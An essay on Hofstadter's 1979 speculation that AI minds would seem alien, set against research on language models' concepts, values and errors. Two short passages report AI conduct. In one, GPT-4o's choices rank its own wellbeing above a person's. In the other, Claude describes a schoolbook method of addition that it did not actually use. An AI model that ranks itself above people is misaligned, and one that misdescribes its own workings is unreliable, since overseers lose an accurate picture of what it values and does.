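# Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that AI minds would differ from people more than people differ from each other

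## What Hofstadter wrote in 1979

Douglas Hofstadter is an American cognitive scientist. His first book, the Pulitzer Prize-winning *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid* (1979), uses the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, the artist M. C. Escher and the composer J. S. Bach to explore how thought and a sense of self can arise from parts, such as neurons, that do not think. Chapter XIX, on the prospects of artificial intelligence, ends with a list headed "Ten Questions and Speculations". In the ninth, Hofstadter guessed that intelligent programs would probably differ from people more than most people differ from one another, because the "body" housing such a program would shape what it found important.

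Hofstadter deliberately avoided calling his speculations "answers." He wrote that they were personal opinions that might change as he learned more and as the field developed (several later did). He used "AI program" to mean an "Actually Intelligent" program, so the ninth speculation concerns a kind of machine that nobody had built in 1979. The programs he could examine then did not come close to qualifying. They included PARRY, which imitated the conversation of a paranoid patient, and SHRDLU, which moved imaginary blocks in response to typed English.

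Large language models are today's obvious candidates for the kind of AI Hofstadter speculated about. A large language model ("model" for short) is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a vast body of mostly human writing, and after each batch of predictions a training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the fragments that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. Developers don't program in concepts such as "noun" or "king"; the model learns whatever helps it predict. The pretrained model can continue many kinds of text but has no settled character. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations, ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable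 results, until it succeeds more often at the tasks and behaves like a chosen character, or persona, usually a helpful assistant. A prompt or more training can change this persona. People dispute whether any of this amounts to actual intelligence, but they agree that these models learned from human writing without having a human body.

### The ninth speculation

Hofstadter's imagined questioner objects that he seems to expect AI programs to be "virtually identical to people" and asks whether there will be any differences. Hofstadter makes four claims in his one-paragraph reply.

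Hofstadter began by writing that the differences between AI programs and people will probably be "larger than the differences between most people". He gave no scale for measuring them. "Most people" allows for exceptions, so the claim could hold even if some pairs of people differ as much as a person and a program do. The sentence does not cover how much programs would differ from each other.

Hofstadter's reason was that he found it "almost impossible to imagine" that the "body" housing a program would not affect it deeply. So unless the program had an "amazingly faithful replica of a human body", and he saw no reason why it should, he thought it would probably have "enormously different perspectives" on what is important and what is interesting. His premise rests on what he could imagine rather than on an experiment, and his conclusion goes further than the premise supports. A body might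 deeply affect how a mind judges distances, say, or divides up time, and still leave it caring about roughly what people care about. He did not explain why a program's body should affect its interests in particular.

The quotation marks around "body" are Hofstadter's. He seems to have meant whatever houses a program and connects it to the world, which could be a robot's frame or just a camera and a keyboard. He did not mention the material the program runs on, which philosophers call the substrate (neurons in people, chips in computers), though the ninth speculation is easy to misread as a remark about silicon.

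After a digression about a lion, Hofstadter guessed that any AI program would, "if comprehensible to us, seem pretty alien". The condition limits the claim to programs that people can at least partly understand; he made no guess here about utterly incomprehensible ones. The word "seem" refers to how strange a program strikes people, which may not match how much it differs from them, since a program might differ enormously without showing it in conversation.

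He ended by claiming that "for that reason" people will have a very hard time deciding whether they are dealing with an AI program or just a "weird" one. He seems to have thought that a real but alien intelligence and a merely odd program would both probably produce strange output, so strangeness couldn't distinguish them. Since Hofstadter derived this from the claim that AI minds would be alien, a program that seemed thoroughly familiar would remove his reason for it. People might still struggle to recognise intelligence in such a program, because imitation can also produce familiarity.

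### Why the questioner expected no differences

The protest about "virtually identical" makes sense only in light of the eight speculations before it, in which Hofstadter gave his future machine many human weaknesses.

Hofstadter thought a program would one day write beautiful music, but not soon, because music is a language of emotions and the program would first need emotions as complex as ours. It would have to "wander around the world on its own" and know grief, hope and world-weariness at first hand to compose as Chopin or Bach did. He expected these feelings to arise as by-products of the way the program was organised, as he believed they do in people, rather than being programmed directly, and he thought nobody would ever write a "falling-in-love" subroutine.

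Hofstadter also speculated that a thinking computer might add slowly. Its circuits would be fast, but a mind has no access to its own circuitry, just as a shopper cannot load a grocery bill into her neurons. An intelligent program would hold the number 2 as a full concept, tied to "couple," "deuce" and the dots on dominoes, and these associations would slow its arithmetic. Its makers could give it a pocket calculator, as a person might use one. The intelligent part would still make mistakes, even though the calculator, which has no mind, would be reliable.

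Hofstadter also thought that no one could make an intelligent program cleverer or fonder of baseball by changing a setting in its memory, because he expected such traits to emerge from the workings of the whole program. He ruled out tuning a program to act like one person and then like another. An intelligent program would not be "chameleon-like, any more than people are", since it would depend on the constancy of its memories. In his seventh question, he asked whether a program would have a "heart" beyond what the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had called "senseless loops and sequences of trivial operations". He answered that anyone who could see to the bottom of the program, as if it were a shallow pond, would find only the loops. But he expected the pond to be too deep and murky for that, and he thought people would see a heart anyway.

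About superintelligence he said that he did not know. If human reflexes were ten times faster or slower, he remarked, people might have developed an entirely different set of concepts, and a creature with a radically different view of the world might have few points of contact with us. So by the eighth speculation he was already moving away from the human-like machine. (The tenth question is whether building an intelligent program would bring an understanding of consciousness, free will and the "I". His reply begins "Sort of".)

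The traits these programs share with people, which are moods, mistakes and a stable personality, mostly come from how the programs are built. Only the passage on music requires anything like a human life. A machine could have all the other traits and still care about things that no person cares about.

### The chess forecast

One of the eight was clearly tested within twenty years. Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and he speculated that there would not. He thought programs might come to beat everyone, but they would not be "exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", to look at what one is doing from above, and that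 nobody could confine a program with this ability to chess.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue proved the prediction wrong. Ernest Davis already judged it "thoroughly disproved" in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which he wrote after Deep Blue had lost a match to Garry Kasparov but before it beat him in 1997. The machine could by then beat almost anyone else, yet Davis pointed out that it had astonishingly little knowledge of chess. It could produce "a next move of extraordinary quality", but it could not answer whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

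Davis nonetheless thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find the machine's weaknesses and play to them, which is the ability Hofstadter had in mind. Kasparov lost the rematch, so his win no longer served as an example. Davis had allowed for this, writing that even if a later machine won, a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptive than one who cannot. That may well be true, but it is no longer a forecast about chess. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that play at the highest level required a general mind, with a general mind's moods. Deep Blue had no general mind, so it was not an AI program in his sense and is not evidence for or against the ninth speculation. It does give some reason to distrust his inferences from what a program can do to what it must be like.

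### Earlier versions of the idea

Hofstadter quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein as writing, "If a lion could speak, we would not understand him." Elizabeth Anscombe's translation of the *Philosophical Investigations* has "could not understand him", which is stronger. Commentators still disagree about the remark, and some complain that Wittgenstein knew nothing about animals. On one common reading, understanding what someone says requires sharing much of the life in which the words are used, so a lion might speak in perfect sentences and we still would not understand it. Hofstadter found the comment amusing, and it reminded him of the gentle lion in Henri Rousseau's painting *The Sleeping Gypsy*. He then objected, "But how does Wittgenstein know?" His own position is milder than Wittgenstein's, which rules out understanding, because he predicted that AI would be strange to us but left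 open the possibility of understanding it.

Alan Turing had already linked interests to bodies in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948). He considered making a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery, with cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels. The machine would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, at some danger to the public, and would still have "no contact with food, sex, sport and many other things of interest" to a human being. Turing thought this method sure but too slow. He proposed starting with a brain more or less without a body and setting it to work on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive and most human of these activities, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. (Language models have since learned languages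 without either.) Turing's report was first published in 1968, so Hofstadter could have read it, though his ninth speculation doesn't mention it. He did know Turing's better-known 1950 paper, which he discusses at length in the preceding chapter. In the 1950 paper, Turing suggests that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream would make friendship between it and a person harder.

A third predecessor appears in chapter XIX itself. Hofstadter tells a very short story about a girl called Margie, who "cried and cried" after her new balloon blew into a tree and burst. He writes that a program might grasp every fact in the story and still not really understand it until it too had cried and cried. He credits this kind of point to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and then became a critic of his field. Hofstadter calls the issue very deep,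 but grants that it was a little early to worry about computers crying.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer's "socialization", by which he meant the way it acquires knowledge from its experience of the world, must differ from a human being's, and so its intelligence must always be alien with respect to "a certain range of human affairs". In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote more broadly that no "other organism, and certainly no computer", can confront human problems in human terms (quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*).

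Hofstadter used the word "alien" three years after Weizenbaum did, and with far less confidence. He wrote "probably" and "my guess" where Weizenbaum wrote "must" and "always". Their reasons also differ. People could in principle give a machine without a body a partly human upbringing by raising it on human conversation and books. That would weaken Weizenbaum's argument but not affect Hofstadter's.

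### The same mind on other hardware

The ninth speculation is in tension with much of the rest of the book. Hofstadter distinguishes the brain's neurons from the symbol level, where a person thinks in active concepts. He argues that if the patterns at that level have their own laws, one could in principle "skim" them off the neurons and run them on something else. If they depend on neurons, or a simulation of neurons, then intelligence is "brain-bound". He leans towards the first possibility. In chapter XVII he adds his AI Thesis, that as machines grow more intelligent, their underlying mechanisms will converge on those of human intelligence, since "all intelligences are just variations on a single theme".

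In Hofstadter's (1981) *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a fictional philosophy student named Sandy holds a similar view. Sandy argues that thinking already goes on in several billion physically different brains, and concludes that "what's important, then, is the abstract pattern, not the medium". If that is right, an AI program with a human kind of pattern would not necessarily seem alien.

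The two views are compatible because substrate and body can vary separately. If engineers copied the symbol level of a human mind onto chips and connected it to an artificial body that got hungry, tired and cold just as a human one does, the substrate would change but the body, in Hofstadter's sense, would not. The body claim would then give no reason to expect alien interests. If a human brain instead grew from the start in a body that navigated by sonar and never needed food, the neurons would be the same, but the body claim would predict very different concerns. Hofstadter's exception for a "faithful replica" of a human body supports this reading, since such a replica would presumably contain no flesh, and the exception would be pointless if he thought only flesh could give a mind human interests.

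The separation is not perfect, because the substrate can affect what a mind finds interesting, at least through its speed. In the eighth speculation, Hofstadter ties people's concepts to their speed of thought, and speed depends partly on hardware. A mind that ran a thousand times faster on chips might find human conversation unbearably slow, whatever body it had.

More trouble comes from the Turing test, in which a machine tries, by typed conversation alone, to make a judge believe that it is human. In several of the ten speculations, Hofstadter writes as if an AI program would pass. Yet he also expected it to seem alien and to be no chameleon, and it is unclear how such a program could convince anyone that it was a person. The 1981 dialogue suggests an answer. Turing based his test on a party game in which a man tries to pass for a woman, and Sandy observes that a man who wins has shown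 good insight into how women think, without becoming a woman. A machine that passed would likewise have "good insights into what it's like to be human". On this reading, a program could know human concerns well enough to talk about them convincingly without having them itself, though it is doubtful that it would still "seem" alien, at least while the game lasted.

Hofstadter also left it unclear whether the body that matters is the one a program has now or the one that shaped what it learned. His wording, the body in which a program "is housed", suggests the current one. But if someone moved a grown woman's mind onto a computer with no stomach, she would still remember decades of eating and might keep caring about food for a long time. Her earlier body would explain that interest, because it shaped what she learned. A language model never had such a body, but it learned from the writing of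 many people who did.

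## Whether the lack of a human body shows in language models

A language model does have a "body" in Hofstadter's sense, though one very unlike a human's. Text reaches the model as tokens, the numbered words and word fragments into which software cuts text, so the model has no direct access to the letters inside a word. (Earlier models often miscounted letters, partly for this reason.) As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the numbers adjusted during training stay fixed once training ends. Everything the model uses from a conversation has to fit into its context, a stretch of text of limited length. Afterwards it keeps nothing of the conversation, unless the developer adds a separate store from which software can copy notes into later contexts. Tools partly take the place of hands. The surrounding software carries out commands in the model's output, such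 as a web search, and adds the results to the context. A company also runs many copies of the same model at once, in thousands of conversations that have no access to one another.

A program's body never gets hungry or tired. If that body determines the program's interests, a language model should care little about food, sleep and sport, and perhaps a great deal about running out of space in its context window.

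### Human concerns learned second-hand

Hofstadter did not consider how much a program might absorb from human writing. People often write about things that matter to them because they have bodies, such as meals, illness, sex and sore feet. Suppose a woman in a story has not eaten since Tuesday, and someone puts soup in front of her. To predict the next sentence well, a language model must somehow take into account how much the soup matters to her. Training improves the model's predictions, so the model learns what matters to people without needing any concerns of its own.

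*Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026) borrows the term "inherited phenomenology" from Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard for the idea that training data carry concepts based on human bodies. It adds that getting from human embodiment to machine embodiment still takes a complex translation. *Language writ large* takes a more sceptical view, arguing that models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words to things through sensing and acting, and that some of the models' apparent depth may come from constraints within language itself. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by checking which human concepts models recover from text.

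### How models and people rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran such a test on 4,442 English words. They used two sets of ratings that psychologists had already collected. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting and easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses (including interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body.

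The researchers gave almost the same instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini, and ran each model four times. The models kept replying that they had no biological body and so could not experience anything by sensing or moving. The researchers therefore changed the question to how far "human beings" experience each thing.

The models agreed with people best on the features that name no particular sense or movement, less well on the senses and worst on movement. For pleasantness, the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's average ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4, where 1 means that both put the words in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For actions of the foot and leg it was only 0.38 and 0.58, according to an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does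 Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

People also disagree with each other about such things, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that it did.

| Model | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
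| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as coordinates, so that "pasta" should lie closer to "noodles" than to "roses", and compared the distances between words in the models' ratings with those in people's. The OpenAI models matched people almost as closely on sensory ratings as on non-sensory ones, but much less closely on movement ratings. For the Google models, agreement fell as far on sensory ratings as on movement ratings.

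The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. One is that writers may seldom mention how their bodies move, which would make the information scarce in text. The other, the only one in which having a body matters, is that concepts of movement may depend more on having moved.

Training on images seemed to make models' ratings more like people's. GPT-4 and Gemini, which the researchers classed as having learned from both images and text, agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did, especially on features related to sight. The correlation with human ratings of how strongly people experience things by seeing was 0.76 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5. The strength of a feature's association with vision in human ratings explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% in Gemini's.

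I would be natural to conclude that each added sense makes a model more human, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies made many other changes between these models and published little about them. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, narrowed the gap by training GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words. This small OpenAI model accepts images, yet it had done worst on sight, with a correlation of −0.08. On a test of 1,572 words, the match between its pattern of distances and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses even improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training in a question-and-answer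 format helped far less. The model was again learning second-hand, from the ratings of people with bodies, but the result shows that a model can close much of the gap without any physical change.

For the body claim, the most relevant features are probably pleasantness and excitement, since they come closest to what people find important or interesting. The models did well on both. They did worst on which limbs a thing involves, which has less to do with anyone's priorities. (Xu and colleagues caution that emotional excitement may itself depend on bodily states, so "non-sensory" does not mean "bodiless".)

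*The Grounding Gap* (2026) argues that models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people. If part of the difference is that models bring up emotions and other internal states less often, that would be better evidence for Hofstadter's speculation than their ratings of human feelings, because a model that can rate feelings when asked may still neglect to mention them unprompted.

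### What people born blind know about sight

Studies of people born blind are another way to find out how much language can convey. For *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (2019), Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar in meaning the verbs were in each of 2,041 pairs. The two groups' judgments about verbs of seeing were indistinguishable. Blind participants separated a quick "peek" from a long "stare", and distinguished verbs for light, such as "blaze" and "glow", by its intensity and steadiness.

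Speed, Poort and colleagues, in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, used almost the same task as Xu and colleagues. They asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, how strongly "people" experience 100 things through each sense. The groups' ratings for vision did not differ, though one might have expected them to. Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch in every category except animals, so their own experience affected their answers.

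Language doesn't convey all visual knowledge. Speed and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows, perhaps because people rarely think to mention that difference.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. On average, an individual sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with the same group's. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's answers. All three gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects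 such as an instruction manual.

Their explanations differed. A blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. It had apparently learned to explain itself from people who had looked at manuals. (Xu and colleagues classed GPT-4 as a model trained on images, which shows how little outsiders know about its training.)

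Models handled colour metaphors less well. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study led by Lisa Aziz-Zadeh in which colour-blind and colour-seeing adults made very similar associations between colours and abstract words. A GPT model's associations differed from both groups'. The model often failed to explain unfamiliar metaphors, such as a meeting that made someone "burgundy", while painters explained them best. Most colour-blind people see some colours, so their results do not show that language alone is enough to learn these associations.

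These studies make it plausible that language can replace one missing sense, but they don't show that it can replace all of them. A person born blind still eats, sleeps, feels pain and grows up among people, and can use these experiences to make sense of talk about seeing. A text-only model has no such experiences.

### How a model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a clear case in which a model used an unfamiliar internal method to reach a familiar answer. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To do this, they built a more readable stand-in for the model from components that respond to recognisable things, and followed how these components influenced one another. They then checked the result by altering the corresponding activity in the model itself.

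The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer. The other found the last digit using something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and the explanation came from human textbooks.

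Hofstadter guessed that a thinking program might add slowly because it could not reach its own circuits. He was right that it can't reach them. The chips that run a model do exact arithmetic very quickly, but the model can't send them 36 and 59 to add, so it has to use whatever method it learned in training. Developers often give models a calculator or let them run code, much as he suggested. He was only partly right about speed, since a model adds two small numbers faster than most people can, though it takes billions of elementary operations to do what a pocket calculator does in a handful.

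The case is weak evidence that the lack of a human body shows in language models. The two paths probably result more from the model's design and its training to predict text than from its lack of hands, and people also estimate sums and remember which digits go together. The case does show that a model's description of itself is poor evidence of how it works, which matters when researchers ask models what they value.

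### What models value and talk about

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed about 308,000 conversations in which Claude's replies involved some judgment, and catalogued more than 3,000 values that the replies expressed. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common, and Anthropic trains Claude to display them. People hold these values too, particularly at work, but few would put professionalism so near the top of what matters in life.

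In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated the weights that best explained their choices. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Most people would reject this ranking, but it is a strange weighting of things people already value, whereas Hofstadter expected an "enormously different" view of what is important.

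A model mostly talks about whatever its user wants, so its own interests, if it has any, might show more clearly when there is no user. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that when researchers connected two copies of Claude and gave them an open-ended prompt, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of the conversations. Many then exchanged thanks and spiritual reflections, sometimes in Sanskrit or emoji, before falling nearly silent.

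Hofstadter also guessed that AI programs would be "extremely curious" about AI. These conversations show a strong tendency of that kind in one company's models, but they are only weak evidence that the curiosity comes from being an AI. Anthropic had trained Claude to be curious and to treat questions about its own nature as open. Its training text presumably included a lot of fiction about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. Two copies with the same habits can also reinforce each other's enthusiasm, so that a slight leaning grows into an apparent obsession.

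*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that this step restores human values as well as beliefs. If so, some of the difference between models and people depends on how a model describes itself, which developers can change without giving it a body.

### Why a difference need not come from the body

Language models have no human body, but they also differ from people in what they learn from and in what their training rewards, so no one can tell from a strange answer alone which difference caused it. A model that rarely mentions feelings might do so because it has no body, because its developer discouraged it from claiming feelings, or because its training text contained so many encyclopaedia entries and manuals.

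A better test would hold the data and the training goals fixed and vary only the body. Nobody can yet do this for a whole human life. Comparing models with and without image training comes closer, but only if the models are otherwise alike, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not. Wu and colleagues instead held the body fixed and changed the training, which removed much of the difference. The part they removed cannot have been an unavoidable result of lacking a body.

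The same problem affects evidence against Hofstadter. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. If it is embedded deeply, a text-only model has learned indirectly from human bodies, because it has absorbed the results of other people's seeing and touching. Its familiar interests then don't show what a program would care about if it had learned without any human record. Hofstadter may have been right about such a program, though nobody has built one that can discuss its interests.

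### Body or chips

Even a difference that did not come from training could come from the body through which a mind acts or the substrate on which it runs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that the body matters because concepts such as harm and assault presuppose someone with a body that others can hurt, move or restrain. A language model can apply these concepts correctly without being vulnerable in these ways. The paper argues that connecting the model to a robot would not simply fix this, because a child acts in the world before learning to talk, while the model would have learned language first. It acknowledges that the importance of embodiment is more contested than that of some other requirements it proposes, such as causal reasoning.

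Macrine (2026) argues that throughout human evolution, the only creatures that conversed fluently were ones that had to maintain themselves, could come to harm and persisted through time. Chatbots converse fluently without any of these traits. Macrine is explaining why people mistake chatbots for agents, but the traits she lists may also explain how a body could give rise to interests, since a creature that has to keep itself alive has a reason to care about food and danger. A robot that had to find its own electricity and avoid falls might have similar concerns.

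Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, argues that hardware might matter separately. He calls a mind "enbrained" to the extent that particular physical parts carry out its main functions, keep doing so over time and serve that mind alone. Human brains largely fit this description, but ordinary computers do not, because they reuse the same general-purpose circuits for many functions and programs. Shiller suggests that enbrainment could affect whether a system has mental states and what makes it the same mind from one moment to the next. He does not argue that it would change what a mind finds interesting, so his argument supports a difference between AI and people but not Hofstadter's reason for expecting one.

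Shiller expects that robots may benefit from dedicated hardware because they must respond quickly on the spot, while the servers that run chatbots will probably continue to use shared hardware. Giving an AI program a body might therefore also change its "brain", which could make the effects of the two hard to separate in practice.

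## Comparing AI–human differences with differences among people

Hofstadter compared the distance between a typical program and a typical person with the distance between two typical people. To test his claim, researchers must measure both on the same scale. A study that reports only the distance between a model and people cannot settle the claim, however large that distance is, because two people might be just as far apart.

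### Why an average model can be closer to people than they are to each other

Suppose a psychologist scores people on several unrelated traits, such as talkativeness and fondness for risk. She scales the scores so that each trait has the same spread around its average, a standard deviation of 1. To get the distance between two people, she squares the difference between their scores on each trait and adds up the squares.

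If traits are measured in standard deviations, the expected squared difference between two random people on one trait is 2, because each person's deviation from the average contributes 1. On k independent traits it is 2k. A model exactly at the human average adds no deviation, so its expected squared distance from a random person is only k. If the model is d standard deviations from the average on every trait, the expected squared distance is k(1 + d²), which exceeds 2k only when d is greater than 1.

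| Pair | Expected squared distance | With five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Two random people | 2k | 10 |
| A random person and a model at the human average | k | 5 |
| A random person and a model 1.5 standard deviations off on every trait | k(1 + 1.5²) | 16.25 |
| Two copies of the same model | 0 | 0 |

A model with a bland temperament can be more similar to people than people are to each other. But a population of such models would be unlike any human population, because every member would have the same temperament.

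A single unusual trait can also be enough to make the claim true. A model that is average on four of the five traits will still be further from people than they are from each other if it is more than about 2.24 standard deviations from the average on the fifth. Roughly one person in forty is that far from the average on any given trait, so some people would also meet this test. Hofstadter allowed for them by writing "most people".

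### Values

When language models answer questions about values, their answers tend to be closest to those of people in rich Western countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT each question from the World Values Survey 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. The survey covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 nations, the greater a nation's cultural distance from the United States, the less its answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70).

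The study places GPT and national populations on the same map, so GPT's distance from people can be compared with the distances among them. GPT sat near the rich Western countries on the two statistical dimensions that captured the most variation, but was an outlier from every human population on the third and fourth. In a separate test of thinking style, GPT had to pick the two most closely related items from sets such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in some cultures tend to pair things of the same type (hair and beard), while people in others pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT fell within the human range, nearest to the Dutch, Finns, Swedes and Irish.

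The survey comparison uses national averages, which differ much less than individuals do. Suppose that in the five-trait example national averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a model is 0.8 from the world average on every trait. The expected squared distance would be 1.6 between two random nations and 4 between the model and a random nation, so the model would look like an outlier. But the expected squared distance would be 8.2 between the model and a random person, which is less than the 10 between two random people. Hofstadter's claim would therefore hold for this model when it is compared with nations, but not when it is compared with individuals.

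*Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's answers to 47 of the survey's questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. A country's wealth predicted its closeness to the model better than whether it was Western, and East Asia and Russia were relatively close. Telling the model which country to answer for brought its answers only slightly closer to that country's. These distances show whose values the model is nearest to, but testing Hofstadter's claim would also require knowing how far apart the countries are.

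Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) did consider the distances between countries. They asked a multilingual model for moral judgments in several languages and compared its answers with two large surveys. The answers varied with the language but did not preserve the pattern of moral differences between nations, so prompting a model in a country's language seems a poor substitute for surveying people there. The model again matched rich Western countries best.

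### Mistakes

Two observers can be equally good at recognising objects and still fail on different pictures. Researchers compare their mistakes using error consistency, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted in *Beyond accuracy* from a standard statistic for agreement between raters.

The measure has to allow for chance. If two observers each get 90% of images right, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% by chance alone, in the sense of being right or wrong together. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

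error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 91% of the images, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always succeed and fail on the same images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate observers, a score of 0.5 is what one would expect if one observer copied the other's result on half the images and answered independently on the rest.

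In 2020, Hofstadter's claim clearly held on this measure. Geirhos and his co-authors used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. For a network built to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

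Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. The most human-like model was CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text, but its agreement score of 0.281 was still below the agreement between people. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, recognised more of the images than people did but scored only 0.169. On five of the image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models made more human-like mistakes, and some came close to people. This pattern did not hold for the other twelve sets, which included rotated and noisy pictures.

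The latest follow-up, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), found that some models now match people on silhouettes. It compared 45 models' answers on 80 silhouettes with earlier answers from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the average error consistency between two people, 0.489. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that figure, or about 0.38.

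Scores between pairs of people varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. Scores comparing each person with the other nine ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so a middling model's mistakes were more typical than those of the least typical person. Most people were still closer to the group than most models were.

The measure is noisy, which affects these comparisons. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, far more than 80. When they reanalysed the 2021 results, they confirmed that people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but could not reliably rank most of the models.

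The measure also penalises a model for being much more accurate than people. If a person gets 72% of images right and a model gets 95%, their results must differ on at least 23% of the images, and their error consistency can't exceed about 0.24, even if the model fails only where the person does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low agreement in earlier work to such differences in accuracy. Higher accuracy is a real difference from people, but it doesn't show that the images that are hard for a model differ from those that are hard for people.

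Some newer tests don't compare people with each other. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people and concludes that the differences are still large. But only one person saw each image, so nobody can tell from these data how well two people would have agreed.

### Concepts

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) examines how models group objects. In an odd-one-out task, models chose which of three objects was least like the other two. The researchers collected 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, and used them to calculate 66 coordinates for each object, so that objects the models treated as similar lay close together.

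The resulting map resembled the human one. According to Xinhua (2025), the 66 dimensions correlated strongly with activity in human brain areas that respond to particular categories, and models that take images as well as text matched human choices better than text-only models. Images may not be essential, since *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned from text alone also predict people's judgments and align with brain activity.

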